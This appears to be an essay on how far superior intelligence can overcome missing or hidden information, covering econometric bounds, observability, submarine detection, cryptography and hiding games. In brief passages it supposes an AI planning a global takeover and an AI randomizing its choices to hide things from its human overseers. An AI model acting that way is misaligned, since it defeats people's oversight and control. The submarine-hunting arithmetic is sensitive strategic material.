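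Real experiments also have gaps. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, notes that people drop out or don't take the treatment assigned to them, and that participants may differ from the people a policy is meant for. If participants resemble only 60 percent of that wider population, the trial narrows the average result for the whole population only to a range 40 points wide, by the same formula as for polls. A small experiment can also mislead about a large programme. Training a hundred people may help them get jobs, but training everyone in a city may leave them all competing for the same vacancies.

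### Hidden states and Kalman's test

Engineers often need to know the condition of a machine they can only partly measure. A system is observable if its complete hidden state can be worked out from what its sensors record. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives a test of observability for linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values.

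Consider two water tanks, only one of which has a gauge. Write x for the amount of water in the tank with the gauge and z for the amount in the hidden tank. Each hour they change according to

next x = a·x + b·z

next z = c·x + d·z,

and the engineer knows a, b, c and d. The first reading is simply x, or 1·x + 0·z. The second is a·x + b·z. Kalman's test puts these weights into a grid with one row for each reading:

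| | weight on x | weight on z |
|---|---|---|
| first reading | 1 | 0 |
| second reading | a | b |

The rank of the grid is the number of rows that contribute something new. If b is not zero, the rank is two, which matches the number of unknowns, so two readings are enough to find both. If b is zero, the second row is the first multiplied by a, and the rank is one.

Suppose the visible tank keeps 90 percent of its water each hour and receives 20 percent of the hidden tank's. The gauge shows 100 litres and, an hour later, 110. Of those 110 litres, 90 were already in the visible tank and 20 came from the hidden tank, which must have held 100 litres at the start of the hour.

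Suppose the pipe runs the other way, so that water flows only from the visible tank into the hidden one. The gauge reads 100, 90, 81 and so on, whether the hidden tank started empty or nearly full. The engineer can calculate how much water the hidden tank has gained, but not how much it held to begin with, and more readings would not help. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the general rule that in a system with n variables, any state still hidden after n readings will remain hidden forever.

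Experimenting on the system does not solve this problem. Kalman proves that an engineer who applies known inputs and records the outputs can identify only the part of the system that the inputs can affect and the outputs reflect. Pouring a bucket of water into the hidden tank would not reveal its level unless the tank overflowed where someone could see it, which would amount to a second sensor. The owner therefore needs another gauge, unlike a researcher with confounded medical records, who can address the confounding with an experiment.

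Sometimes a sensor is adequate but takes its readings at the wrong times. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of an oscillating particle whose position is recorded but not its speed. A pendulum that takes two seconds to swing back and forth behaves in nearly the same way. If a camera photographs it every second, starting when it is at its lowest point, every picture will show it there, whether it is swinging or hanging still. More pictures at the same interval would not show whether it is moving, but one taken half a second after any of these would. An observer who understood pendulums would know to change the schedule.

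Kalman's test shows only whether a system is observable when the readings have no errors. If the hidden tank passes on only a thousandth of its water each hour, the system is still observable in theory, but an error of one litre in the second reading would change the estimate of the hidden tank by 1,000 litres. In this case a longer record can help, because the hidden tank does slightly affect the readings.

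A hidden state can harm an agent only if it eventually affects something the agent records or cares about, but it may leave no sign in the agent's data before then. For example, an intruder who reads every file on a company's network may find no trace of an offline backup and learn of it only when the company uses it to recover.

### How far the conclusion reaches

For Dominitz and Manski, intelligence lies mainly in drawing up a realistic list of the ways the world might be. The list should be long enough to avoid false certainty but no longer than good evidence allows. They do not count fast calculation as intelligence, since an abacus also speeds up arithmetic. They have doubts about current machine learning because, in the published research they reviewed, the software usually fills gaps with invented values, on the assumption that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They found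 no machine-learning work that used weaker assumptions and reported a range.

Dominitz and Manski see no general reason to believe that this assumption becomes safer as a dataset records more about each person, although many researchers think it does. If it did, AI systems trained on vast amounts of data would have an advantage. Economists, for example, observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people tend to turn down work that pays less than they are willing to accept. Of two people with the same age, education and experience, one may have a recorded wage and the other not because they differ in the wages they were offered or would accept. Recording more about each person may or may not account for that difference.

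These criticisms apply to one method, the use of software to fill gaps in data, and a general-purpose AI doesn't have to reason that way. It could read Manski's work and report ranges, as a careful econometrician would. Dominitz and Manski accept that some future AI might find an approach that no human can currently imagine, but they firmly believe that the current path will not lead there.

The bound of width m limits any method, but only for a given set of data and only if the reasoner assumes nothing about what is missing. A superintelligence could not escape it just by making stronger assumptions, because these would make its conclusions less credible, a tradeoff Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. But it could look for evidence that makes a strong assumption believable. A pollster's call log might already contain some. If people who answer only on the fifth attempt have much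 the same views as those who answer on the first, then people who never answer may not be very different either. A system that could read everything and follow up every lead would probably be much better than people at finding such neglected evidence.

Solomonoff induction gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability, but Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They prefer to keep every hypothesis that fits the data and choose an action that does reasonably well under all of them. Their intervals also need assumptions, though, for instance that pollsters choose phone numbers at random and that voters answer truthfully. In practice, much therefore depends on how well someone can tell credible assumptions from the rest, and nobody has measured how much better than humans a machine could become at that.

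Such judgement matters most when there are no comparable cases to learn from. Dominitz and Manski mention climate science, where several models fit the record reasonably well and there is only one climate history to test them on. A superintelligence might understand clouds and oceans far better than we do, but it could not rerun the twentieth century with different emissions. An AI planning to take power from every government at once would face a similar difficulty. Nobody has done this, so the AI would have to predict how people would react from smaller events, such as coups and wars, and from assumptions about how closely those resemble a global takeover.

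## Finding a signal in noise: the case of nuclear submarines

A submarine on patrol always disturbs the water around it, unlike the hidden tank, whose level never affected the gauge. But the disturbance is usually much weaker than the background. Navies have worked for decades on telling the two apart, so submarine hunting provides some of the best evidence on how far improved reasoning can make up for a faint signal. Much of that evidence is secret, and the published detection ranges are rough.

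A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and relies on staying hidden. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (Williams, 2020) explains that an enemy that knows a country has warheads concealed at sea also knows that the country can always strike back. This ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack, called a secure second strike, is meant to deter a disarming strike, which would destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could use them. Missile silos stay in one place, so submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy, almost entirely because they are hard to find. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025), an MIT thesis, notes that a submarine is not especially hard to destroy once it has been detected.

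An attacker would have to find nearly all of a country's missile submarines at once. Suppose the country has ten at sea, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. At least one submarine would survive about two times in three, and a single US Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all ten, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance of finding each one.

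That calculation assumes that the chances of finding each submarine are independent, which may not be true. If all ten submarines share a design flaw that makes them easy to hear, an attacker who can find one can probably find the rest, and the chance of finding all ten could be close to 90 percent. A superintelligence would look for a shared weakness of this kind. The attacker would still need all ten positions at the same moment, because the submarines move and a position from yesterday is of little use.

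### The sonar equation

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies search mainly by listening. Passive sonar consists of underwater microphones that emit nothing and therefore don't give away the listener. Engineers estimate what it can detect with the passive sonar equation:

signal excess = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT.

Every term is in decibels, a scale on which adding 10 multiplies the power by ten and adding 6 multiplies it by about four. The values in this table are illustrative.

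| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | strength of the submarine's sound one metre away | 120 |
| TL, transmission loss | how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar, here over 10 km | 80 |
| NL, noise level | background sound from waves, ships and animals | 65 |
| AG, array gain | how much the sonar reduces that noise by combining many microphones | 20 |
| DT, detection threshold | signal-to-noise ratio needed for a reliable decision | −5 |

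The submarine's sound arrives at 120 − 80 = 40 decibels. Combining the microphones lets the sonar favour one direction and reject noise from the others, which lowers the effective noise from 65 to 45. The signal is then 5 decibels below the noise, or about a third as powerful. Since the threshold is also −5, the signal excess is zero, which by convention means that the sonar detects the submarine half the time. The source level is not far-fetched. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, mentions a Chinese source from the early 2000s that put China's Jin-class missile submarines at 120 decibels. (Underwater decibels use a different reference level from those in air, so this is nothing like a rock concert.)

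Each side controls only some of these terms. The submarine's designers and crew determine the source level, and the ocean largely determines the noise. The hunter can lower the transmission loss by placing sensors closer, or raise the array gain by building longer arrays. Better software mostly lowers the detection threshold, although it can also raise the gain of an existing array. A superintelligence with only the recordings could not change how loud the submarine was or how far away the microphones were.

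### Listening for longer

If sound travels evenly in all directions, its power is spread over the surface of a growing sphere. Doubling the distance quadruples the surface, so the sound arrives with a quarter of the power, a loss of 6 decibels. In the example above, the signal excess drops from zero at 10 km to −6 decibels at 20 km.

The hunter can recover those 6 decibels by listening longer. A simple energy detector averages the sound power over some period and checks whether the result is higher than noise alone would produce. The random variation in that average shrinks with the square root of the listening time. To detect a signal a quarter as strong, the detector needs a quarter of the variation, so it needs 16 times the listening time. If one minute is enough at 10 km, the detector needs 16 minutes at 20 km and more than four hours at 40 km. In four hours, a submarine moving at 10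 km an hour would travel 40 km, which is as far as the detection range.

The factor of 16 comes from measuring only total power. A detector supplied with the exact waveform in advance would need only four times as long for each doubling of distance. No submarine hunter has the exact waveform, but rotating machinery produces fairly steady tones, and software that recognises them can do better than a detector that measures only total power. This leaves room for better algorithms to improve detection, up to the performance possible with the exact waveform.

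Listening longer also helps only if conditions stay constant. If the background noise rises by 10 percent during a recording, a detector that measures only total power can't distinguish that rise from a submarine that adds 10 percent to the noise, however long the recording. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan Island, a small change in direction can change the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, an extra 20 decibels of loss cuts the range at which a submarine can be heard from 10 km to 1 km. Sound can also carry much farther than the simple formula predicts if layers of water trap it.

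A Chinese naval study reported by Stefanick shows how wide the resulting uncertainty is. It estimated how far away US listening systems could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide that leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific. For a submarine moving slowly, as missile submarines on patrol usually can, the estimates ran from 5 to 63 km for a large array on the seabed and from 1 to 6 km for an array towed behind a ship. For a fast submarine, they ran from 50 to 90 km for the seabed array and from 3 to 49 km for the towed one.

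*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) models how warmer water affects underwater sound and finds that detection ranges shrink in most of the areas it studies.

### Detections and false alarms

A sonar's software has to decide whether each reading comes from a submarine or is only noise. A threshold low enough to catch weak signals also lets through many false alarms, and raising it to exclude them means missing real submarines. According to Stefanick, a search over a large area involves thousands or millions of these decisions every hour.

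Suppose the software checks a million readings an hour, and the noise follows a bell curve. If noise exceeds the detection threshold once in a thousand readings, the software would raise about a thousand false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold, which noise exceeds once in a million readings, would reduce that to about one. Suppose also that a submarine raises the reading by four times the typical random variation. The stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting it in a single test from 82 percent to 23 percent. Listening twice as long would bring the chance back to 82 percent, provided the submarine stayed in range and the noise stayed the same.

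To carry out a disarming strike, the hunter has to track a submarine after detecting it. Tracking software joins successive detections into a path, so it creates a false track when several false alarms happen to line up like the path of a real submarine. False tracks can multiply quickly, and nothing in the detections distinguishes them from true ones. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, tracking algorithms can fail even with unlimited computing power. The density at which this happens depends on the sensors and targets.

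This limit applies to software that receives only a list of detections, which leaves out most of the recorded sound, and not to every method. An algorithm that combines the raw recordings from many sensors before deciding whether anything is there can follow weaker signals and create fewer false tracks. But it needs much more data from every sensor, and undersea communication links are slow and easy to disrupt. Intelligence can partly replace better microphones, but only if someone builds a network that can carry the data.

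### Searching an ocean

Suppose a sensor detects every submarine within 10 km and nothing beyond, so that it covers a circle of 314 square km. US missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square km. If we use 30 million for illustration, dividing by 314 gives roughly 95,000 sensors. The circles must overlap to avoid gaps, which raises the minimum to about 115,000, plus spares for sensors that break down or drift away.

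The number of sensors needed depends heavily on the range at which each one can detect a submarine. If sound spreads evenly, a gain of 10 decibels multiplies the range by about 3.2 and the area by ten, so 9,500 sensors could cover the same area as 95,000. The effect is the same whether the 10 decibels come from better software, longer arrays or a noisier submarine. By the same arithmetic, a navy that makes its submarines 10 decibels quieter forces the hunter to deploy ten times as many sensors.

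A hunter can also use a few moving sensors instead of many fixed ones. If T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once, the chance of having found a randomly moving submarine after time t is

1 − e^(−t/T),

where e is about 2.718. One full sweep gives only 63 percent, because the submarine may move into water that the hunter has already searched. Reaching 95 percent takes three times as long as a single sweep.

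Stefanick applies this kind of reasoning to a search by ten US attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, for five missile submarines, each somewhere in its own area of 600,000 square km. The assumptions favour the searchers, who know the boundaries of the five areas, detect everything within 10 km, never have a false alarm and meet no resistance. Their chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days, and they would still have to follow each submarine they found until they found the last one. The waters where US missile submarines patrol are about ten times larger, so a search there would take about ten times as long.

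A superintelligence might do better than a random search if it could work out where captains prefer to go. In an article published by City St George's, a university in London, electronic warfare expert David Stupples says he expects AI to learn how submarines navigate and avoid detection, and to forecast where they are likely to be. Halving the search area would halve the search time, a large gain from reasoning alone. But the AI would have much less to learn if captains chose their routes at random.

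### Quieting, decoys and jamming

The submarine's owner can respond to every improvement in detection. Engineers mount the machinery on supports that keep vibration from reaching the hull, and they shape propellers to make less noise. Quieting has been so successful that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew detects the other. In 2009 the British HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, both carrying nuclear missiles, ran into each other in the Atlantic. But once a submarine is much quieter than the ocean around it, further quieting brings little benefit.

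A hunter who hears nothing can switch to active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. This works against silent submarines, but the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, so it has time to leave. Coatings on the hull also absorb part of the pulse.

Decoys make it harder for a hunter to tell whether a signal comes from a real submarine. A crew can record a real submarine and play the sound in a loop from an underwater drone. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises such a drone, the Surrogat, with a range of about 1,400 km, although Stefanick cautions that outsiders can't confirm whether it works. Shallow water makes a decoy more convincing because it filters out the high frequencies that might distinguish the copy from the original. If the two sound the same by the time they reach the microphone, no analysis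 of that recording will separate them. A hunter would have to move closer or use another kind of sensor, such as one that detects the steel hull.

Jamming drowns out the signal or breaks the links between sensors. It is especially effective against a large network, which depends on moving data to one place. The hunter also takes risks by staying in defended waters. If the defender's sensors would find the hunter three times as fast as the hunter would find the missile submarine, the defender has a 75 percent chance of finding the hunter first.

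For these reasons, Stefanick expects new technology to help the defender more than the attacker over the next 20 years. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in seas close to home, where they can maintain fixed sensors, recharge drones and fly patrol aircraft. An attacker would have to do the same work secretly and far from its own bases. US missile submarines rely more on quietness and the size of the open ocean.

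### What better processing can add

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026, *International Security*) examines the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez judges that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection, and he calls the improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

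Stefanick similarly argues that there are fundamental limits on what any algorithm, including AI, can extract from noisy, cluttered and deceptive data. He reports that neural networks can beat older software at recognising sounds when they have enough training data, and that the most successful systems combine them with knowledge of ocean physics. But their performance still falls as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Defenders may also gain more from AI, because they can record their home waters continuously and check the software's conclusions against the known movements of their own vessels.

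The limits are real, but neither author measures how close today's software comes to them. A superintelligence might model the sound paths in a given stretch of sea better than any navy does, recognise a worn bearing from a faint tone, and reject false alarms that would fool a human operator. In principle, each ability would lower the detection threshold, and every 6 decibels gained would double the range. It could also study decades of recordings to learn what each class of submarine sounds like.

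None of this helps in parts of the ocean that have no sensors. Old recordings may reveal a submarine's habits, but not its current position. Covering those waters takes more sensors, ships to deploy them, and links to collect their data. Two sensors that pick up the same sound from different places can also fix the position of its source, while a single passive sonar usually gives only a direction, even with better processing.

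### The case for a transparent ocean

Other experts expect the ocean to become transparent, with sensors able to detect submarines almost anywhere. In the best-known forecast of this kind, the Australian National University's *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) judge this likely by the 2050s, and from some perspectives very likely. They expect progress in hiding to reduce the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely". During the Cold War, by contrast, Western navies cut their submarines' noise by orders of magnitude.

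The forecast rests on expert opinion. At a two-day workshop, the researchers listed the technologies that might matter and judged how strongly progress in one would drive progress in another. Each question started at 50 percent, and "likely" meant about 75 percent. Software then combined the judgements into a forecast. As Bradbury and colleagues point out, nobody can predict science in detail more than about a decade ahead, so asking about broad areas is reasonable. But the software cannot make the forecast more reliable than the opinions behind it. The researchers' definition of transparency also requires only that sensors may detect large objects in the water, whereas a disarming strike would require tracking every submarine at once despite decoys and jamming.

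Quantum magnetometers might also detect submarines, because a steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field and these sensors can measure extremely small changes in it. But the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so Coy calculates that a sensor ten times as sensitive would have only slightly more than twice the range. He estimates a maximum range of about 10 km for devices likely in the near future, and cites an estimate that covering the oceans at that range would take about a million floating sensors. Noise may be the tighter limit. Some existing devices can measure changes of about 0.0001 nanotesla, but in a test on an aircraft, random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla, a hundred times larger, remained even after noise reduction.

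Price could matter more than sensitivity. National Security Journal reports that Chinese engineers say they have built a drone-mounted magnetometer that matches the one NATO countries use but is far cheaper. The maker of the NATO device claims a range of 1,200 metres. With that range, a drone flying at 100 km an hour could sweep about 240 square km an hour, so around 5,200 drones in the air at all times could pass over 30 million square km once a day. This calculation is optimistic because it ignores false alarms, weather and refuelling. A submarine could also travel 240 km between passes, so following up each detection would take more drones.

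Cables are another way to get many sensors cheaply. Sound slightly strains an optical fibre and changes the light scattered back along it, so one cable can act as a long row of microphones. China completed a shore-based fibre-optic listening array in 2010, and in 2017 its state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a broader plan for five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. Cables can monitor a strait well, but they stay in one place and an enemy can cut them.

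Underwater drones could go where there are no cables. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of them could eventually expose US missile submarines. Stupples adds that a swarm could combine many weak signals, each meaningless alone, into a confident detection. The statistics are sound if the signals are independent and the drones can communicate. Stefanick objects that communicating reveals the drones. If they could signal each other secretly only within 10 km, a relay to follow submarines across 10 million square km would need about 100,000 drones, even if each could travel much farther.

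According to National Security Journal, a Chinese study claims that an AI system directing a submarine hunt could cut a submarine's chance of escaping detection to 5 percent. The system chooses where to search, adjusts the sensors, and responds when the submarine zigzags, goes silent or releases decoys. It is not yet in service, so the figure is a projection. If the figure comes from simulated hunts, it depends on how realistic the simulated ocean and decoys were, and on whether the hunters began with a rough idea of where the submarine was. Even if the figure is accurate, with ten submarines and a 95 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is only 60 percent.

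### What a large lead in AI might change

Some writers on AI strategy think that a country far ahead in AI could expose its rivals' submarines within years. They argue that AI would do decades of sensor research in much less time, and automated factories would build the drones. The limits on processing don't apply to this argument, because the AI would collect new data instead of extracting more from existing data. The argument also weakens forecasts like Sanchez's, which depend partly on how fast research and manufacturing advance.

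At an assumed price of $1 million each, 95,000 drones would cost $95 billion, roughly a tenth of what the United States spends on its military in a year, so cost alone does not rule out such a fleet. If an AI invented a sensor with three times the range, the number of drones and their total cost would fall by about nine tenths. But physics may not allow such a sensor, however fast the AI does research. Even if the sensor worked, someone would have to build the drones, spread them across an ocean and learn how they performed in real conditions.

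Rivals would have time to react if they noticed a new surveillance system. Stefanick expects any ocean-scale system to be highly visible, so the other side could prepare jamming and decoys well in advance. A country behind in AI might respond poorly, but some countermeasures, such as playing back a recording, are simple. The most worrying case would be a method that needed few new sensors, such as one that extracted submarine tracks from data that satellites or research buoys already collect. Stefanick finds no evidence that satellites can reliably track deep, slow submarines, but he urges the United States to keep investigating in case some new combination of physical effects and sensors makes it possible.

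### When hiding failed

Submarines have failed to stay hidden before. During the Cold War, US attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines on patrol, sometimes from the moment they left port. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He felt confident that the United States could do something "quite serious" to those submarines at very short notice.

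American submarines avoided most of the search by waiting near Soviet ports, so the Americans did not need to cover the ocean with sensors. Their submarines were also so much quieter that they could follow a Soviet submarine without its crew hearing them. Geography helped too, because Soviet submarines had to pass close to US allies to reach the open sea. Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China, because both now build much quieter submarines.

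A Soviet captain whose sonar picked up nothing had learned very little, because silence was almost as likely with a quiet American submarine behind him as without one. The CIA concluded in 1972 that the Soviet navy knew the Americans had considered trailing its submarines. But Moscow is thought to have learned how vulnerable those submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist whose spy ring sold it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985.

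A government today has the same difficulty in judging whether its submarines are safe. Seeing no sign that a rival can find them is weak evidence, because a rival that could find them would try to hide it. A navy can test its concealment by hunting its own submarines with its best sensors and software, but it can't test against a method that only its rival has discovered.

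## Deliberate concealment: secrets, codes and deception

Unlike nature, an opponent who is hiding adapts to the search. A submarine captain who hears that a navy has built a better sonar will change course, but the sea won't get noisier in response. Similarly, the mechanic's pumps did nothing to make the warning light less reliable.

Suppose a burglar notices that 90 percent of occupied houses have a lit window in the evening, but only 10 percent of empty ones do. Once householders hear of this, they leave lamps on timers when they go away. If 90 percent of empty houses are then lit too, the burglar learns nothing from a lit window. But householders can only fake the signs they know about. A cleverer burglar may realise that nobody puts the bins out at an empty house, and can use that clue until householders learn of it.

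### A code that no intelligence can break

Someone hiding a message can sometimes make the search for it provably hopeless. Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defined a code as perfectly secret if intercepting the coded text gives an eavesdropper no reason to change the probability they assign to any possible message.

The one-time pad achieves this. The sender and receiver share a list of random letters, which they use once and then destroy. To encode a message, the sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. With the pad QXCMB, the message NORTH becomes DLTFI. Other pads would have produced the same text from other messages:

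| Pad | Message that becomes DLTFI |
|---|---|
| QXCMB | NORTH |
| LXZMB | SOUTH |
| ODUGI | PIZZA |

There are 26^5, or 11,881,376, possible five-letter pads, and for any five-letter message, exactly one of them produces DLTFI. Since the sender picked the pad at random, the chance of seeing DLTFI was one in 11,881,376 whatever the message was. The intercepted text therefore doesn't change the relative odds of different messages, and an eavesdropper who thought NORTH three times as likely as SOUTH should still think so. A superintelligence could try every pad in an instant, but it would only get a list of every five-letter string.

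The eavesdropper still learns that someone sent five letters, and when. The method also requires a lot of key material. Shannon showed that perfect secrecy requires as many possible keys as possible messages, so the pad has to be as long as everything the two sides will ever send. Someone must also deliver the pad and keep it safe.

### Codes that depend on hard computation

Most encryption on the internet uses a short key again and again, which gives up perfect secrecy. English is so repetitive that a wrong key almost always produces gibberish. Shannon estimated how much text an eavesdropper needs before only one message makes sense:

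letters needed = bits in the key ÷ bits of redundancy per letter.

Redundancy is the part of the text that the rules and habits of the language already determine, such as the u after a q. Shannon's figure for the redundancy of English works out at about 2.3 bits a letter, so about 55 letters are enough to determine a 128-bit key. Anyone who intercepts a longer message has the information needed to read it and lacks only a calculation, like someone who has the number 8,633 and wants its factors.

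Trying every possible key to a code may take far too long even for a superintelligence. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to get through all 2^128. A mathematical shortcut could avoid most of that work, and nobody has proved that the encryption systems in common use have no such shortcut.

Some systems are more exposed to this danger than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green is fairly relaxed about symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a key, because their designers can scramble the data as messily as they like. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key, needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without a secret. Mathematicians have found only a handful of suitable problems, and Green thinks too few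 people have studied them to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

### Codes that AI weakened in 2026

AI models have started to find such attacks. HAWK was a proposed system for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

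Halving the bits in a key reduces the work of breaking it by far more than half. If a shortcut reduced a 128-bit key to an effective 64 bits, the machine that needed ten trillion years would finish in 18 seconds. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet. Its designers could have restored the security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so they withdrew it.

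The model found the attack on HAWK by reasoning from published research, without secret information, so the earlier failure to find it was due to a limited method. But Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that one cryptographer had been a single modest step from the attack, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. Green sees the attack as a more thorough use of familiar tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics.

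The same model also sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. This attack is limited by data as well as computation, because the attacker must first get the target to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 pieces of text that the attacker has chosen. The full version of AES was unaffected.

In November Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers, use lattices with extra structure that makes them efficient. One of the results is a quantum attack on some problems involving these structured lattices. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers assessed the attack and found that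 if designers scaled up the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

However, the new attack is far slower than the old ones at the sizes people use. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The panel expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its standards. Anthropic also reported no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for them, so the same kind of reasoning can also help people who want to keep secrets.

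A well-known assumption about hard problems can turn out to be false without exposing anyone's data. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which set a minimum rate at which the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows with their size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of the new algorithm improves on trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

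The weaknesses revealed in December are more worrying because they affect systems in use. Three US security agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics, and they do not affect the post-quantum standards.

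Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which systems are weaker. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common on the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that this claim is not in the guidance.

The NSA, the US agency for electronic intelligence, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Switching to better encryption protects new messages but not those already collected. But if the sender used a one-time pad properly, no future discovery in mathematics will reveal the message.

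### A hiding game

Objects can be as hard to find as messages are to read. Suppose someone hides a document in one of n lockers, chosen at random, and a seeker has time to open k of them. The seeker's chance of success is

k ÷ n.

If a document is equally likely to be in any of 100 lockers and there is time to open only five, a child, a detective and a superintelligence all have a 5 percent chance of finding it, whichever five they open. If the first locker is empty, the probability for each of the others rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99, so the seeker has no reason to prefer one over another.

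Knowing how the hider chose doesn't help either, as long as the result of the random draw stays secret. Shannon similarly assumed that an enemy trying to break a code knows the system and lacks only the key, since the enemy will probably find out how the system works eventually.

Intelligence could still raise k by helping the seeker open lockers faster or invent a scanner that sees through their doors. The seeker can also guarantee a 5 percent chance by opening five lockers at random, whatever the hider does. When both sides play well, neither can improve on k/n, so a superintelligent seeker with no better equipment gains only from a hider's mistakes.

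### How hiders give themselves away

Real hiders make many mistakes. Suppose the hider puts the document in one of the ten lockers nearest the exit 80 percent of the time. A seeker who can open ten lockers has a 10 percent chance of finding it by choosing at random, but an 80 percent chance after working out the habit. Most people are bad at avoiding patterns. When asked to make up a series of coin tosses, they tend to switch between heads and tails too often. A hider can avoid patterns by tossing a real coin to make each choice, and an AI system with something to hide from its human overseers would probably randomize its choices too.

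A code that is unbreakable in theory can fail in practice. Shannon's proof that one-time pads are secure assumes that no pad is reused, but during the Second World War the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads twice. If two messages use the same pad, subtracting one coded text from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the original messages. Very few pairs of messages in ordinary language would produce that difference. American codebreakers in the Venona project noticed the duplication and eventually read parts of roughly 3,000 messages, which exposed several spies.

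Other secrets get out through people. John Walker sold the US Navy's secrets to Moscow for years, and encryption can't protect against someone who is authorized to have the key. Fugitives also rely on other people for food, money and news. Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, but the United States found him in 2011 by tracing a courier there.

Records that seem harmless can be just as revealing. In 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes. In January 2018, people noticed bright loops in otherwise dark parts of Afghanistan and Syria, where soldiers had been jogging around their bases. People could find the bases by looking for them on the published map, without collecting any new data.

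A system that could read everything could combine many weak clues. If each clue rules out three quarters of the remaining candidates, ten independent clues are enough to pick out one person in a city of a million. But a hider who knows which clues the seeker relies on can plant false ones, as submarine crews do with decoys. AI also makes it easier to fake documents, voices and photographs. The best clues are therefore those the hider can't fake or hasn't thought of faking.

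### Superhuman poker without seeing the cards

Poker combines hidden information with deliberate deception, and a simplified hand shows how much a player can achieve without knowing the opponent's card. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and Anna holds a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. She can bet $100 or show her card. If she bets, Ben has to decide without seeing the card whether to match her bet or give up the pot.

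If Anna bets only when she has the winning card, Ben should give up whenever she bets. Anna then wins the $100 pot half the time, for an average of $50 a hand. If she also bets with a random half of her losing cards, one bet in three is a bluff. When Ben matches her bets, he wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 two times in three, so he averages zero, the same as if he gives up. Whatever he does, Anna makes $75 a hand on average, and a superintelligence in Ben's seat could not reduce that without some clue to her cards.

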